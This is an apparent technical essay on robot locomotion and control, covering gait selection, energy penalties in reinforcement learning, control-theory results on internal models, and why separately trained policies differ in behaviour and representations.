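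For a person with legs 0.9 m long, the limit is $\sqrt{9.81 \times 0.9} = 2.97$ m/s, or about 10.7 km/h. The usual switch at $V = 0.65$ corresponds to a Froude number of 0.42 and a speed of 1.9 m/s. A walking robot with legs 0.27 m long reaches the same Froude number at 1.1 m/s. Gait comparisons between small and large robots should therefore match Froude numbers rather than speeds.

The principle holds only roughly among animals. According to *Constraints on muscle performance provide a novel explanation*, animals of widely different sizes switch from walking to running at similar Froude numbers, at least to a first approximation. But Lees, Gardiner and colleagues (2016), in *Locomotor preferences in terrestrial vertebrates*, measured 112 species of birds and mammals from internet videos and found that larger species prefer to walk at lower Froude numbers. Many mammals also do not walk with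 the stride lengths that similarity predicts, as Raichlen, Pontzer and Shapiro (2013) note in *A new look at the Dynamic Similarity Hypothesis*. According to *Dynamic similarity and the peculiar allometry of maximum running speed*, scaling by Froude number implies a steady trend in top speed with body size, which real animals don't follow. Mechanics therefore seems to set roughly where walking has to stop, but leaves animals a fair amount of choice below that limit.

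### Gaits that emerge in training

The biped results come from direct optimisation of an idealised body. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, asked whether reinforcement learning finds natural gaits on a real machine. Their robot was a four-legged Unitree A1 with a mass of about 12 kg and twelve motors, and their policy was a small network that set twelve target joint angles a hundred times a second. Nobody told it which feet to move when. The reward was

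$$r = r_{\text{forward}} - 0.04\,\boldsymbol{\tau}^{\mathsf T}\dot{\mathbf q} + r_{\text{alive}}$$

where the first term rewards walking straight at a target speed and the last rewards staying upright. The middle term charges for energy: it multiplies each motor's torque $\tau$ by its joint's speed $\dot q$ and adds up the results.

They trained three policies with identical settings apart from the target speed and the survival bonus tied to it. At 0.375 m/s the robot walked, moving one foot after another. At 0.9 m/s it trotted, with diagonal pairs of legs landing together. At 1.5 m/s it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. The footfall sequences stayed the same when they moved the policies from the simulator to the real robot, and a 1 kg load did not change the walk or the trot.

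They also compared the robot's Froude numbers with those at which animals change gait. The robot's three values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, compared with 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 for sheep. The researchers had chosen the three speeds themselves, so the match is less impressive than it looks. But a different, recognisable gait appeared at each speed without anyone programming it, and that does count as evidence.

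When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet on the ground at high frequency. Their movements could burn out real motors, and one policy fell off the simulated terrain after four seconds. Gravity, friction and the body had not changed, so physics and the reward for moving forward were not enough to produce a walk or a trot.

The energy term was not enough by itself either. In the successful runs, the robot had trained on slightly rough ground. On perfectly flat ground, with the energy term still in place, all ten training runs ended in tilted, unstable gaits. Rough ground encouraged the robot to lift its feet higher, and the researchers used it in place of the hand-written reward terms for foot clearance that others had added. The supposedly natural gait therefore depended on physics, the energy term and suitable training ground.

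Training may not find a good gait even when one exists. A single policy trained on all speeds at once learned only to walk and trot, and kept trotting at high speed even though this wasted energy. The researchers attributed this to the difficulty of the optimisation, and got one policy to use all three gaits only by having it first copy the three single-speed policies.

More recent work also separates what physics rules out from what the designer prefers. *LoComposition* (2026) trains a four-legged robot without a built-in gait preference. Constraints define the robot's operating limits, and an energy term determines its gait within them. *Energy-Efficient Gait Adaptation via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also reports that energy penalties can make gaits change with speed, but it adds that policies trained in one piece are sensitive to the weight of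 each reward term. If a modest change in a weight changes the gait, two laboratories with the same robot can get different behaviour without either making a mistake.

Energy may also be the wrong thing to minimise. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), which considers eleven four-legged gaits, notes that stability, energy and robustness may each favour a different one. On difficult terrain, avoiding a fall may explain gait changes better than saving energy does. Researchers who report that a gait is optimal therefore need to state what they optimised for.

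### Two motors, one force

The legged robots had to balance and keep moving, which rules out many behaviours. An arm on a fixed base has fewer such limits and often has more joints than its task needs, a surplus called redundancy. The physiologist Nikolai Bernstein made redundancy a central problem in the study of human movement, asking how the nervous system chooses among the infinitely many combinations of joint angles that put a fingertip on a target.

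A pair of motors is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose both push on the same load, with forces $a$ and $b$, and the task requires a total force of one unit:

$$a + b = 1$$

Any pair of motor forces that sums to 1 works, including $(0.5, 0.5)$, $(0.8, 0.2)$ and $(2, -1)$, where the second motor pushes against the first. On a graph, these solutions form a straight line. If the reward depends only on the total force, every point on the line is optimal, and further training gives no reason to prefer one.

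Physics allows any pair on the line $a + b = 1$, and a penalty on effort determines which pair is best. If the penalty is $a^2 + b^2$, substituting $b = 1 - a$ gives $2a^2 - 2a + 1$, which is smallest at $a = 0.5$, so the motors share the load equally. If the second motor's effort is weighted four times as heavily, the penalty becomes $a^2 + 4b^2$, or $5a^2 - 8a + 4$. Its minimum is at $a = 0.8$, so the best pair is $(0.8, 0.2)$.

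Minimising some quantities does not select one solution over the others. If both motors turn at the same speed $\omega$, their total mechanical power is $a\omega + b\omega = \omega$ at every point on the line. The energy term that Fu and colleagues used is a sum of this kind, so it would not select a solution to the two-motor problem. Each driven joint on their robot has its own motor, so this particular tie can't arise there.

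The weight of the cost matters as much as its shape. Under $a^2 + b^2$, moving from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.8, 0.2)$ raises the effort from 0.50 to 0.68. If the reward multiplies effort by 0.01, the difference in reward is 0.0018. On paper the problem has one solution, but a training algorithm that estimates rewards from noisy trials may not notice so small a difference. Walking and running near $V = 0.95$ present the same difficulty. (How much training runs really do scatter is a matter for a later section.)

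### Correcting only what matters

Redundancy also makes a single controller's movements vary from one attempt to the next. People hit a target reliably but rarely repeat the exact movement. Todorov and Jordan (2002), in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination*, argued that this variability is part of the best strategy for a noisy body, since a good controller corrects only deviations that interfere with the task.

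Suppose noise shifts the two motors' forces from $(0.5, 0.5)$ to $(0.6, 0.4)$. The total is still 1, so no correction is needed. If noise shifts them to $(0.6, 0.6)$, the total is too high and both forces should be reduced. If a controller corrects only errors in the total, the forces will vary a lot along the line where they sum to 1 and only a little across it.

A companion paper, *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, gives the general version. Let $v^*(x)$ be the cost that an optimal controller can still expect to pay from state $x$ until the end of the task. A deviation is redundant if it leaves $v^*$ unchanged. For a broad class of systems, the best control signal is

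$$u^* = -R^{-1}G^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla v^*(x)$$

where $R$ describes how costly each control signal is, $G$ describes how the signals move the body, and $\nabla v^*$ is the direction in which the expected cost rises fastest. Where $v^*$ is flat its gradient is zero, and so is the control signal. Correcting a harmless deviation would only waste effort, and it could also add noise, because noise in the motor system grows with the size of the command.

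Todorov and Jordan illustrated the principle with three simulations. In one, two points moving along a line start 20 cm apart and must stop at the same place, wherever that is. Under optimal control they always finish close together, but where they meet varies substantially between trials. In another, the midpoint of the two points must end at zero, and it hardly varies, while the distance between the points does. In the third, a point must pass through two small targets on its way to a final one. Its path varies least at the targets, and making one target smaller reduces the variation there further.

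These results make it harder to compare the behaviour of different policies. Two recordings of the same policy can differ in ways that don't affect the task, and a researcher who compared raw joint angles might mistake them for two different solutions. A researcher could also mistake two policies for the same solution because they follow the same average path, when they may respond differently if something pushes the robot off it. A fair test has to measure the variation within each policy first, then check whether the policies differ by more than that, both in the directions that affect the task and in those that don't.

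### Thousands of gaits for one robot

A walking robot with more joints than it needs can walk in a very large number of ways. In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), Cully, Clune and colleagues prepared a large set of alternative gaits in advance so that a six-legged robot could recover quickly from damage. A simple rhythmic controller with 36 adjustable parameters drove the robot's 18 motors, without a neural network or feedback from the ground.

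Gaits were classified by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, which gives $5^6 = 15{,}625$ possible types for a robot with six legs. An algorithm made random changes to existing gaits, simulated each new gait for five seconds, and kept it if it was the fastest so far of its type. After 40 million simulations, it had found gaits for about 13,000 of the types.

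Each of the 13,000 gaits in the collection was the fastest found of its type, but gaits needed no minimum speed to be included, so they are not equally good ways to walk. The total also depends on the grid, since dividing ground-contact time more finely would have produced more types from the same robot.

Even so, many of the gaits were reasonably fast. Their simulated speeds averaged 0.24 m/s, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.07 m/s. On the real robot, a standard hand-designed gait that alternates between two sets of three legs also reached 0.24 m/s, and the fastest gaits the method found had a median speed of 0.32 m/s. A typical gait in the collection was therefore about as fast as the standard gait and about a quarter slower than the best, although simulated and real speeds are only approximately comparable. A robot with this body can cross a room using a great many different gaits,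 but far fewer would qualify if it had to move at close to its maximum speed, and a penalty for energy use would probably rule out more.

Damage also narrows the choice of gaits. When the robot lost a leg, fast gaits across large regions of the collection stopped working, leaving only a few good ones to find. After adapting, the robot reached a median speed of 0.21 m/s, compared with 0.04 m/s for the standard gait on the damaged robot.

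Cully and colleagues also tested an arm with eight joints that moved in a flat plane. They built a collection of more than 11,000 postures for it, each placing the gripper at a different position. Two numbers fix the gripper's position, so the eight joint angles leave roughly six degrees of freedom at each reachable position (fewer at the very edge of the arm's reach). For each position, the algorithm kept the posture with the most equal joint angles, because the researchers had chosen that as the measure of quality. A different measure could have filled the same positions with different postures.

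The hexapod's collection shows which ways of moving the body allows. An algorithm designed to search for variety produced it, and ordinary training, which doesn't aim for variety, might find only a small part of it. But the collection does rule out the strongest version of the physical argument, that a body and a task leave only one workable way to move.

### Which tasks are tight and which are loose

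Physics and the body constrain good behaviour most tightly in fast legged movement. Walking stops being possible as the Froude number approaches 1, and at any speed a controller has little time to correct a fall. A small lean in a 0.9 m inverted pendulum grows by a factor of about 2.7 every $\sqrt{L/g} = 0.3$ seconds, so without correction it grows nearly thirtyfold in one second. If the robot must also save energy, most of the remaining gaits use too much. It is therefore reasonable to expect separately trained policies that perform well to use similar gaits when the robots have the same body, speed and energy penalty. Those gaits may still be mirror images of each other, because a symmetrical robot can gallop equally well with its left or its right leg leading.

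Physics and the body only partly determine how a robot moves slowly on easy ground. Walking takes much less energy than running at low speed, but a robot may shuffle or tap its feet instead if its reward has no energy term. Any convergence on the same gait therefore depends heavily on the reward, and researchers who use similar reward formulas could mistake a shared convention for a law of mechanics.

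Physics and the body constrain behaviour least in slow manipulation by an arm with spare joints. Specifying a gripper's position and orientation takes six numbers, so an arm with seven joints can usually hold an object in place with a continuous range of postures. It can also reach each posture by many routes and at many speeds. Moving slowly weakens the energy argument, because the forces needed to accelerate the arm fall to a quarter when a movement takes twice as long. Some postures still need more motor torque than others to hold against gravity, but that affects training only if the reward or the demonstrations reflect it.

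A task that can be done in many ways can still require precision at certain moments. A robot that plugs in a cable may approach the socket from many directions, with its elbow high or low, but in the last few millimetres the plug has to line up with the socket. The simulated point that passed through small targets also varied least where it had to be precise. Two good policies for the cable task should therefore move the plug in nearly the same way at the socket, but may have little in common before then.

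## Must controllers that behave alike also compute alike?

Even where physics leaves only one good way to move, it constrains the motor commands, not the calculation that produces them. The argument that physical constraints lead controllers to learn the same features therefore also assumes that controllers with the same behavior compute in the same way. This has been proved for simple linear controllers, but the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy.

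### When behaviour determines the internals

Take a controller that holds one joint of a robot arm at a target angle. At each step it receives the error $e(t)$, which is the gap between the target and the actual angle, updates its memory, and sends a command $u(t)$ to the motor. If every operation is linear, the controller has the form

$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,e(t), \qquad u(t) = C\,x(t)$$

where $x$ is the memory, a list of numbers that engineers call the state, and $A$, $B$ and $C$ are fixed matrices. The controller is minimal if no linear controller with fewer state variables responds to errors in the same way.

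In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kálmán worked out how far behaviour determines such a controller. Suppose two minimal controllers start with empty memories and send identical commands for every possible sequence of errors. Then exactly one invertible matrix $T$ translates the state $x$ of one into the state $z$ of the other, and it also converts the matrices:

$$z = Tx, \qquad \hat A = TAT^{-1}, \qquad \hat B = TB, \qquad \hat C = CT^{-1}$$

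This is because some sequence of errors leads to each state of a minimal controller, and any two states produce different responses to at least some future errors. Each state therefore corresponds to a distinct pattern of responses to future errors, and two minimal controllers with the same behaviour have the same set of patterns.

With a single state variable, $T$ is just a number. Compare these two controllers:

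$$x(t+1) = x(t) + e(t), \quad u = 0.5x \qquad\text{and}\qquad z(t+1) = z(t) + 5e(t), \quad u = 0.1z$$

Both controllers add up past errors and push the arm in proportion to the total. The first stores this total as $x$, and the second stores it as $z$ in units five times smaller, so $z = 5x$ at every step. If both start from zero, no experiment on the arm could distinguish them.

We can add a variable $w$ to the first controller, with $w(t+1) = 0.9\,w(t) + e(t)$, and leave the output at $u = 0.5x$. The new variable is a fading record of recent errors and has no effect on the motor.

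| Step | Error $e$ | $x$ | $z$ | $w$ | Command $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | 15 | 2.90 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 1.61 | 1.0 |
| 4 | – | 3 | 15 | 2.45 | 1.5 |

At steps 2 and 4 the one-variable controller is in the same state, $z = 15$, but the enlarged controller is in two different states, because $w$ is 2.90 at one step and 2.45 at the other. Their states therefore no longer match one to one, though their commands are still identical. We can compute $z$ as a linear function of $(x, w)$, but we cannot recover $w$ from $z$. An interpretability researcher examining the enlarged controller would find a clear feature for "recent error" but would be wrong to expect it in the one-variable controller.

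Trained networks resemble the enlarged controller because they usually have far more units than their task needs. A spare unit that doesn't change the robot's movements doesn't change the reward either, so rewarding good movement creates no pressure to remove it. The unit may carry something meaningful or something left over from early in training.

Nonlinearity causes a separate problem. A third controller could store the cube of the total, $z = x^3$, and take the cube root before every update and every command. Each of its states would match exactly one state of the original, but the relationship would be a curve. If $x$ takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 equally often, the best straight-line fit between $x$ and $z$ explains only 89% of the variance.

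Kálmán's result also assumes that the controllers produce the same output for every sequence of errors, but a robot encounters only some of those sequences. For example, controllers with outputs $0.5x$ and $0.5\lvert x\rvert$ send the same commands if the load always pulls the arm in the direction that keeps $x$ from going negative. Many robot policies also have no memory. Their hidden layers are intermediate steps in a calculation, and the theorem does not constrain those steps.

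Even for minimal linear controllers, the theorem guarantees only what Yamins and Nayebi call weak alignment. When the controllers have several state variables, the CKA between them can still be low, and a single variable in one may have no counterpart in the other.

### Does good control require a model of the world?

There may be another reason for controllers to share internals. If every good controller had to contain a model of its surroundings, two good controllers in the same surroundings would share that model. People often cite *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) for a theorem to this effect. According to its abstract, any regulator that is "maximally both successful and simple" must match its system part for part.

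The proof shows much less. A regulator gives a response $r$ to a system in state $s$, and $r$ and $s$ together produce an outcome. The best regulators make that outcome as predictable as possible. If a regulator varies its response to $s$, always giving one well-chosen response would do at least as well. So the simplest of the best regulators follows a fixed rule $r = h(s)$, and Conant and Ashby treat that rule as the model. A thermostat that heats below 20 degrees and stops above it follows such a rule, which reduces every temperature to "on" or "off".

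Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the rule may even give the same response to every state, and they don't accept a fixed rule as meaningful evidence of a model. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) called the title and summary of the theorem's original paper perhaps "the most misleading" he had seen on a mathematics paper. The theorem also doesn't cover successful regulators that are more complicated than necessary, as most trained networks probably are.

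### The internal model principle

Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved the internal model principle in 1976. Under suitable assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises the result.

The arm controller shows why. Suppose a constant load $d$ pulls on the joint and, for simplicity, the error is the part of the load the motor has not yet cancelled, $e = d - u$. A controller without memory whose push is nine times the error, $u = 9e$, settles at an error of $d/10$. It can't reach zero error, because it would then stop pushing. The controller that adds up errors halves the error at each step ($d$, $d/2$, $d/4$ and so on), so the error approaches zero. At zero error, its memory follows the rule $x(t+1) = x(t)$, which is also the rule for a constant load.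 To cancel a load that swings back and forth like a pendulum, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

This supports shared internals, since both of the matched controllers contain the same dynamics in different units. But the shared part is small, because each controller contains a copy of the disturbance and need not contain one of the body or the room. Perfect cancellation is also a strong condition. If the memory leaks slightly, so that $x(t+1) = 0.99\,x(t) + e(t)$, the arm settles with an error of $d/51$, or about 2% of the load. A trained policy with such a leak could earn nearly full reward without an exact copy of the disturbance.

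The more general versions of the principle rest on further assumptions. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind one abstract version. The disturbance must run on its own, unaffected by the controller, and the whole system must eventually reach the target states and stay there, whatever its starting point. They found another assumption "rather difficult to motivate". In this version, a "model" is any simplified system produced by a map that is consistent with how the original changes over time. This definition includes trivial cases in which the simplified part carries no information about the rest. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that such definitions are too permissive because they cover systems that use no internal model.

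Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept that some models are trivial and prove a theorem that covers every successful regulator. An observer can always assign beliefs to such a controller's internal states. The observer interprets state $x$ as the belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany $x$ while regulation continues to succeed. These beliefs change consistently as sensor readings arrive. The theorem covers a doorstop, which has one internal state and one belief that never changes. It also covers the paper's example of a detective, whose beliefs depend on every clue. Because the theorem applies to such different controllers, it gives no reason to expect any two to resemble each other.

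### What general agents must know

Richens and colleagues ask for a model in a stronger sense, one that predicts what happens next. They consider an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities for moving between them. The agent sees the whole state and follows a deterministic policy. It also takes instructions, which can be chains of up to $n$ subgoals. For each one, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Let $P$ be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can question the agent can then estimate $P$ with an error of at most

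$$\lvert \hat P - P \rvert \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grasp works with an unknown probability, and the robot's goal is to make 100 attempts of which either at most $r$ succeed or more than $r$ succeed. Its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent bets on more than $r$ successes when $r$ is small, and switches to the other bet when $r$ is near the median number of successes. If it switches at about 30, the grasp works about 30% of the time. With $P = 0.3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and chains of 101 subgoals, the formula limits the error in this estimate to 0.07.

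Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the estimates were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer chains. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random or see only part of their environment, and weakens the requirement that agents be general.

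A second theorem from Richens and colleagues limits the first. If an agent is good only at goals concerning the next step, nobody can recover anything about the probabilities from it, because it needs to know which action is most likely to work but not how likely. A walking policy looks further ahead than one step, since a bad step can cause a fall later. But if it learned only to walk forward, it cannot accept the varied instructions that the first theorem's proof relies on, so that theorem does not guarantee that the policy contains a model. A policy that follows many long instructions comes closer to meeting the assumptions, but the theorem also assumes a finite number of states, and joint angles vary continuously.

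### Having the information and storing it alike

Suppose two robot policies did meet all the assumptions. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only an agent's choices, not its activations, so two agents that make the same choices yield the same estimates even if their internal computations differ. The theorem can therefore show that both policies have the information, but not that they encode it in the same form.

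Two policies can encode the same information in different forms, which affects measures of their similarity. One policy might store the tilt of its trunk, from 0 to 90 degrees, in a single neuron whose activation rises with the angle, while another uses nine neurons, each active only within its own ten-degree band. Both encode the tilt to within ten degrees, but their geometry differs because 5 degrees is closer to 25 than to 85 in the first policy, while all three angles are equally far apart in the second. No neuron in one policy matches a neuron in the other. A linear map can turn the nine neurons into an approximate angle, but it can't turn the single neuron back into nine bands.

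Richens and colleagues infer that a general agent's activations must encode a world model, because the agent's choices depend on those activations. This is true only in a loose sense, because their method needs the agent's answers to many separate questions, and the network computes new activations for each one. The full model may exist only in the network's weights, with the activations never containing all of it at once.

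Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether networks with the same final task end up with the same representations. The experiment used small networks that classify handwritten digits, not control policies, and no network's output affected its later inputs. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same examples in the same order.

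Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and were within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Of 20 pairs, 16 matched within 10,000 weight updates, but their representations still differed. The mean difference score was 0.139, where the score is one minus the average CKA at two layers and zero would mean perfect agreement. The difference remained in five pairs that continued to 50,000 updates, with a mean score of 0.190. It also did not depend on learning the digits in two separate groups, since networks that learned upright and rotated digits in different orders scored 0.162.

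To check whether the networks still had the same information, Mutlu froze them and trained new linear classifiers on their activations. The classifiers' accuracies differed by 0.09 percentage points on average with 500 examples of each digit, and by 0.58 points with 50. Both networks therefore contained the information needed to classify the digits, but it was slightly harder to extract from one of them with few examples.

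An average CKA of 0.86 is still fairly high, so the networks had much in common. But matched pairs disagreed on about 3% of images, so they did not behave identically. Each network's error rate was near 1.5%, which suggests that they made most of their mistakes on different images. Mutlu reports no comparison with pairs that learned the digits in the same order but from differently shuffled examples, so the order of the tasks may matter no more than any other small difference in training. Still, the result shows that equal accuracy and an identical final stage of training are not enough to make representations converge.

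### Pressures that act inside the network

If behaviour leaves the internals open, something else has to select among them. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and Robustness Partition the Solution Space for Memory in Recurrent Networks*, analysed this selection for a very simple memory task. A network receives a brief pulse of size $z$ and must output $z$ after a delay $\tau$. Nothing constrains its output at any other time. The network is recurrent, meaning that its neurons feed back into one another:

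$$\dot{\mathbf x} = -\mathbf x + W\mathbf x + \mathbf b\,u(t), \qquad y = \mathbf c^{\mathsf T}\mathbf x$$

Here $\mathbf x$ is the activity of its $N$ neurons, $W$ contains the weights between them, $\mathbf b$ feeds in the pulse $u(t)$, and $\mathbf c$ reads out the answer $y$.

A network can be efficient by keeping its weights small. For delays longer than a neuron's own decay time, the best such network holds the value in a single self-sustaining pattern of activity, much as the arm controller holds its total. The network's weight matrix has rank one, so it feeds back only that pattern.

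Another way is to keep the total activity small. Holding a value for the whole delay then uses more activity than necessary. The best networks instead pass the pulse through a long series of patterns, amplifying it from a faint signal to full size at the moment of readout. This takes a high-rank matrix with large weights. The total activity can't fall below $\tau/N$, so adding neurons lowers the minimum. A simple chain of neurons, each amplifying the signal from the one before, comes within a factor of about three of that limit.

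The saving makes the network more sensitive to noise. If $E_x$ is the total activity for a pulse of size one, and $E_q$ measures how strongly random noise in the neurons disturbs the output, then

$$E_x E_q \ge \tau^2$$

With 100 neurons and a delay of 5, the lowest conceivable activity is 0.05, and a network that reached it would have a noise sensitivity of at least 500. When Qian and Pehlevan also penalised noise sensitivity, the networks stayed noticeably active throughout the delay.

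A similar contrast appeared in nonlinear networks that had to remember one of two values. When keeping weights small mattered most, each value had its own stable resting state. When keeping activity low mattered enough, the resting states disappeared and the network produced a brief, precisely timed burst instead. An interpretability researcher would describe these as two different mechanisms, although both networks solve the task.

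These results don't conflict with Kálmán's, because the task specifies the output at only one moment and the linear networks produce different outputs before then. Rewards for robots often leave similar freedom, because they score an outcome and leave out much of what leads up to it.

In the activity-efficient linear networks, the patterns that varied most were often not the ones that most influenced the output. Similarity measures that favour high-variance directions, such as CKA, could therefore rate two such networks as very similar even if they differ in the part that produces the output.

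Physics constrains a controller's behaviour, whereas limits on weights, activity and noise sensitivity constrain its internals. The energy penalty that Fu and colleagues used to obtain natural gaits is based on motor power, so two policies that send the same commands receive the same penalty, even if one has a hundred times as much neural activity. An animal uses energy for both its muscles and its neurons, but an artificial network is penalised for its own activity only if the training objective includes a term for it.

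Ordinary training can favour small weights even without an explicit penalty. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent (the standard training method, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error) arrives at the rank-one solution when the initial weights are small. Separately trained policies might therefore develop similar internals even where physics allows them to differ, but the similarity would come from their shared training method rather than a shared body.

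## Why do training runs on the same task produce different policies?

Engineers can train the same robot twice, with the same simulator, reward and algorithm, and get two policies that move it differently. Researchers at first treated this mainly as a problem with scores. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues showed that variation between random seeds, combined with small numbers of runs, can distort the conclusions of reinforcement learning experiments. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) points out that policies with similar final rewards can still behave differently, and therefore fail in different ways.

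Part of the difference comes from the reward, which may not favour one behaviour over another. The rest comes from the actions a policy happens to try early in training, the data it then collects, and the algorithm that learns from those data.

### Rewards that leave behaviour open

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated arm to put a peg in a hole, screw a leg into a table, push a drawer into a cabinet and do several similar tasks. They used the same reward for all of them:

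$$r = r_{\text{success}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{dist}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{reach}} - \text{penalties}$$

The first term is 1 when the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. The second grows as the object gets closer to the goal, and the third as the gripper gets closer to the object. The penalties apply to large or abrupt actions, fast joint movements and unsafe states.

No reward term specifies a strategy, and some of the resulting strategies were unexpected. The drawer policy flips the drawer repeatedly and then pushes it in, without getting a stable grip on it. The table-leg policy presses the leg against the table to get a better grip before screwing it in.

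Different seeds also led to different strategies for the same task. Some of the peg policies turned the peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This works in the simulator, but on a real robot it requires precise timing and an accurate gripper, so it tends to fail. Policies from other seeds transferred to the real robot more reliably.

Such strategies earn almost the same reward if they succeed equally often and equally fast. If joint speeds are in radians per second, a joint turning at 1 radian per second reduces the reward by 0.01 per time step, while the policy earns 1 for a peg in its hole. The strategies perform differently on the real robot because small errors in the simulated timing and contact forces matter much more for a falling peg than for one held firmly.

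To choose between the seeds, Yin and colleagues added random noise to each policy's actions in the simulator and kept the policy that still succeeded most often. This added a requirement that the reward had left out, much like the rough ground that Fu and colleagues needed to get natural gaits. Yin and colleagues report that the noise test predicted real performance well, but they don't report how many seeds they trained or how many policies dropped the peg. The case shows that different seeds can lead to different strategies, but not how often this happens.

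### Exploration that reinforces early accidents

When several strategies earn the same reward, the one a policy learns can depend on chance, because reinforcement learning makes an action more probable after it succeeds. In a simple model, suppose a policy turns the peg by method A with probability $p$ and by method B with probability $1-p$, where $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and $\theta$ is the only adjustable parameter. An attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

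The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts a policy directly to make rewarded actions more probable, adds $\eta(1-p)$ to $\theta$ after each success with A and subtracts $\eta p$ after each success with B. Here $\eta$ is the step size. If the two methods succeed at rates $q_A$ and $q_B$, the average change per attempt is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\theta] = \eta\,p(1-p)(q_A - q_B).$$

Suppose the policy starts at $p = 0.5$ with $\eta = 0.5$. Two lucky successes with A raise $p$ to 0.56 and then to 0.62. If both methods are equally good, the average change is still zero, so the policy doesn't tend to return to an even split. But it now practises A more than B. Once practice has raised A's success rate to 20%, while B's is still 10%, $p$ rises further on average. Random initial weights can have the same effect without any lucky attempts, by starting $p$ at 0.62.

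The factor $p(1-p)$ makes late corrections slow. It is 0.25 when the policy chooses A and B equally often, but only about 0.01 once the policy chooses A 99% of the time. By then the policy rarely tries B, even if B would work better with equal practice.

Practical algorithms are more elaborate, but Yin and colleagues describe a similar problem in robot manipulation. Standard exploration keeps sampling the same narrow range of states and actions, and training gets stuck at solutions that small changes cannot improve. To address this, they started practice attempts from many situations, such as with the gripper reaching for the object, touching it or holding it in the air, or with the object almost at its goal. The policies first learned to succeed from positions near the goal, and later from the beginning of the task. In simulation, they eventually succeeded in about 95% of attempts with the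 peg, 94% with the table leg and 90% with the drawer.

Different seeds still led to different ways of turning the peg. Broader exploration helps a policy find a solution, but it does not make separately trained policies find the same one.

### Data that the policy gathers itself

Early accidents have lasting effects partly because a policy's actions determine its later training data. A policy that often drops the peg collects many examples of falling pegs and few of the alternatives. (Language models trained by reinforcement learning also generate their own data, but they start from a pretrained model.)

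Many algorithms use these data to train a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards counting for less. The estimates can be badly wrong for actions the data do not cover.

Hussing and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy problem in which the only action is to choose a number between −5 and 5. The reward has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2. They supplied training data only for choices between −3 and 0, which left out the peak at 2, and did not let the policy collect more. The value function then overestimated the reward for choices it had no data on. A policy with a narrow spread of choices still learned the peak at −2. When they encouraged more varied choices, the policy moved toward the overestimated ones and ended up at neither peak.

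If the data had covered the other side, the narrow policy would presumably have learned the peak at 2. Similarly, two robot policies that begin by collecting different data can each learn a good solution from their own data while having little evidence about the other's solution.

### Making separate runs agree

Hussing and colleagues also tested whether a change to the training algorithm could bring the policies from separate runs closer together. They built on maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping actions varied. With this bonus, the best policy chooses each action with probability

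$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1 and $\alpha$ is called the temperature. At a high temperature the policy chooses almost at random. At a low one it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The temperature determines how much a disagreement about values affects behaviour. Suppose one run estimates the values of two actions as 1.0 and 1.1, and another as 1.1 and 1.0. The table compares the resulting policies using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ over the actions that the first policy takes. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical.

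| Temperature | Run 1, probability of second action | Run 2, probability of second action | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.475 | 0.005 |

At the lowest temperature, a disagreement of 0.1 produces opposite behaviour. At the highest it makes almost no difference.

Hussing and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the two runs' value estimates for any action in state $s$, and choose a number $\kappa$ for how much divergence to tolerate. If both runs use a temperature of at least $\Delta/\kappa$, then

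$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2) \le 2\kappa.$$

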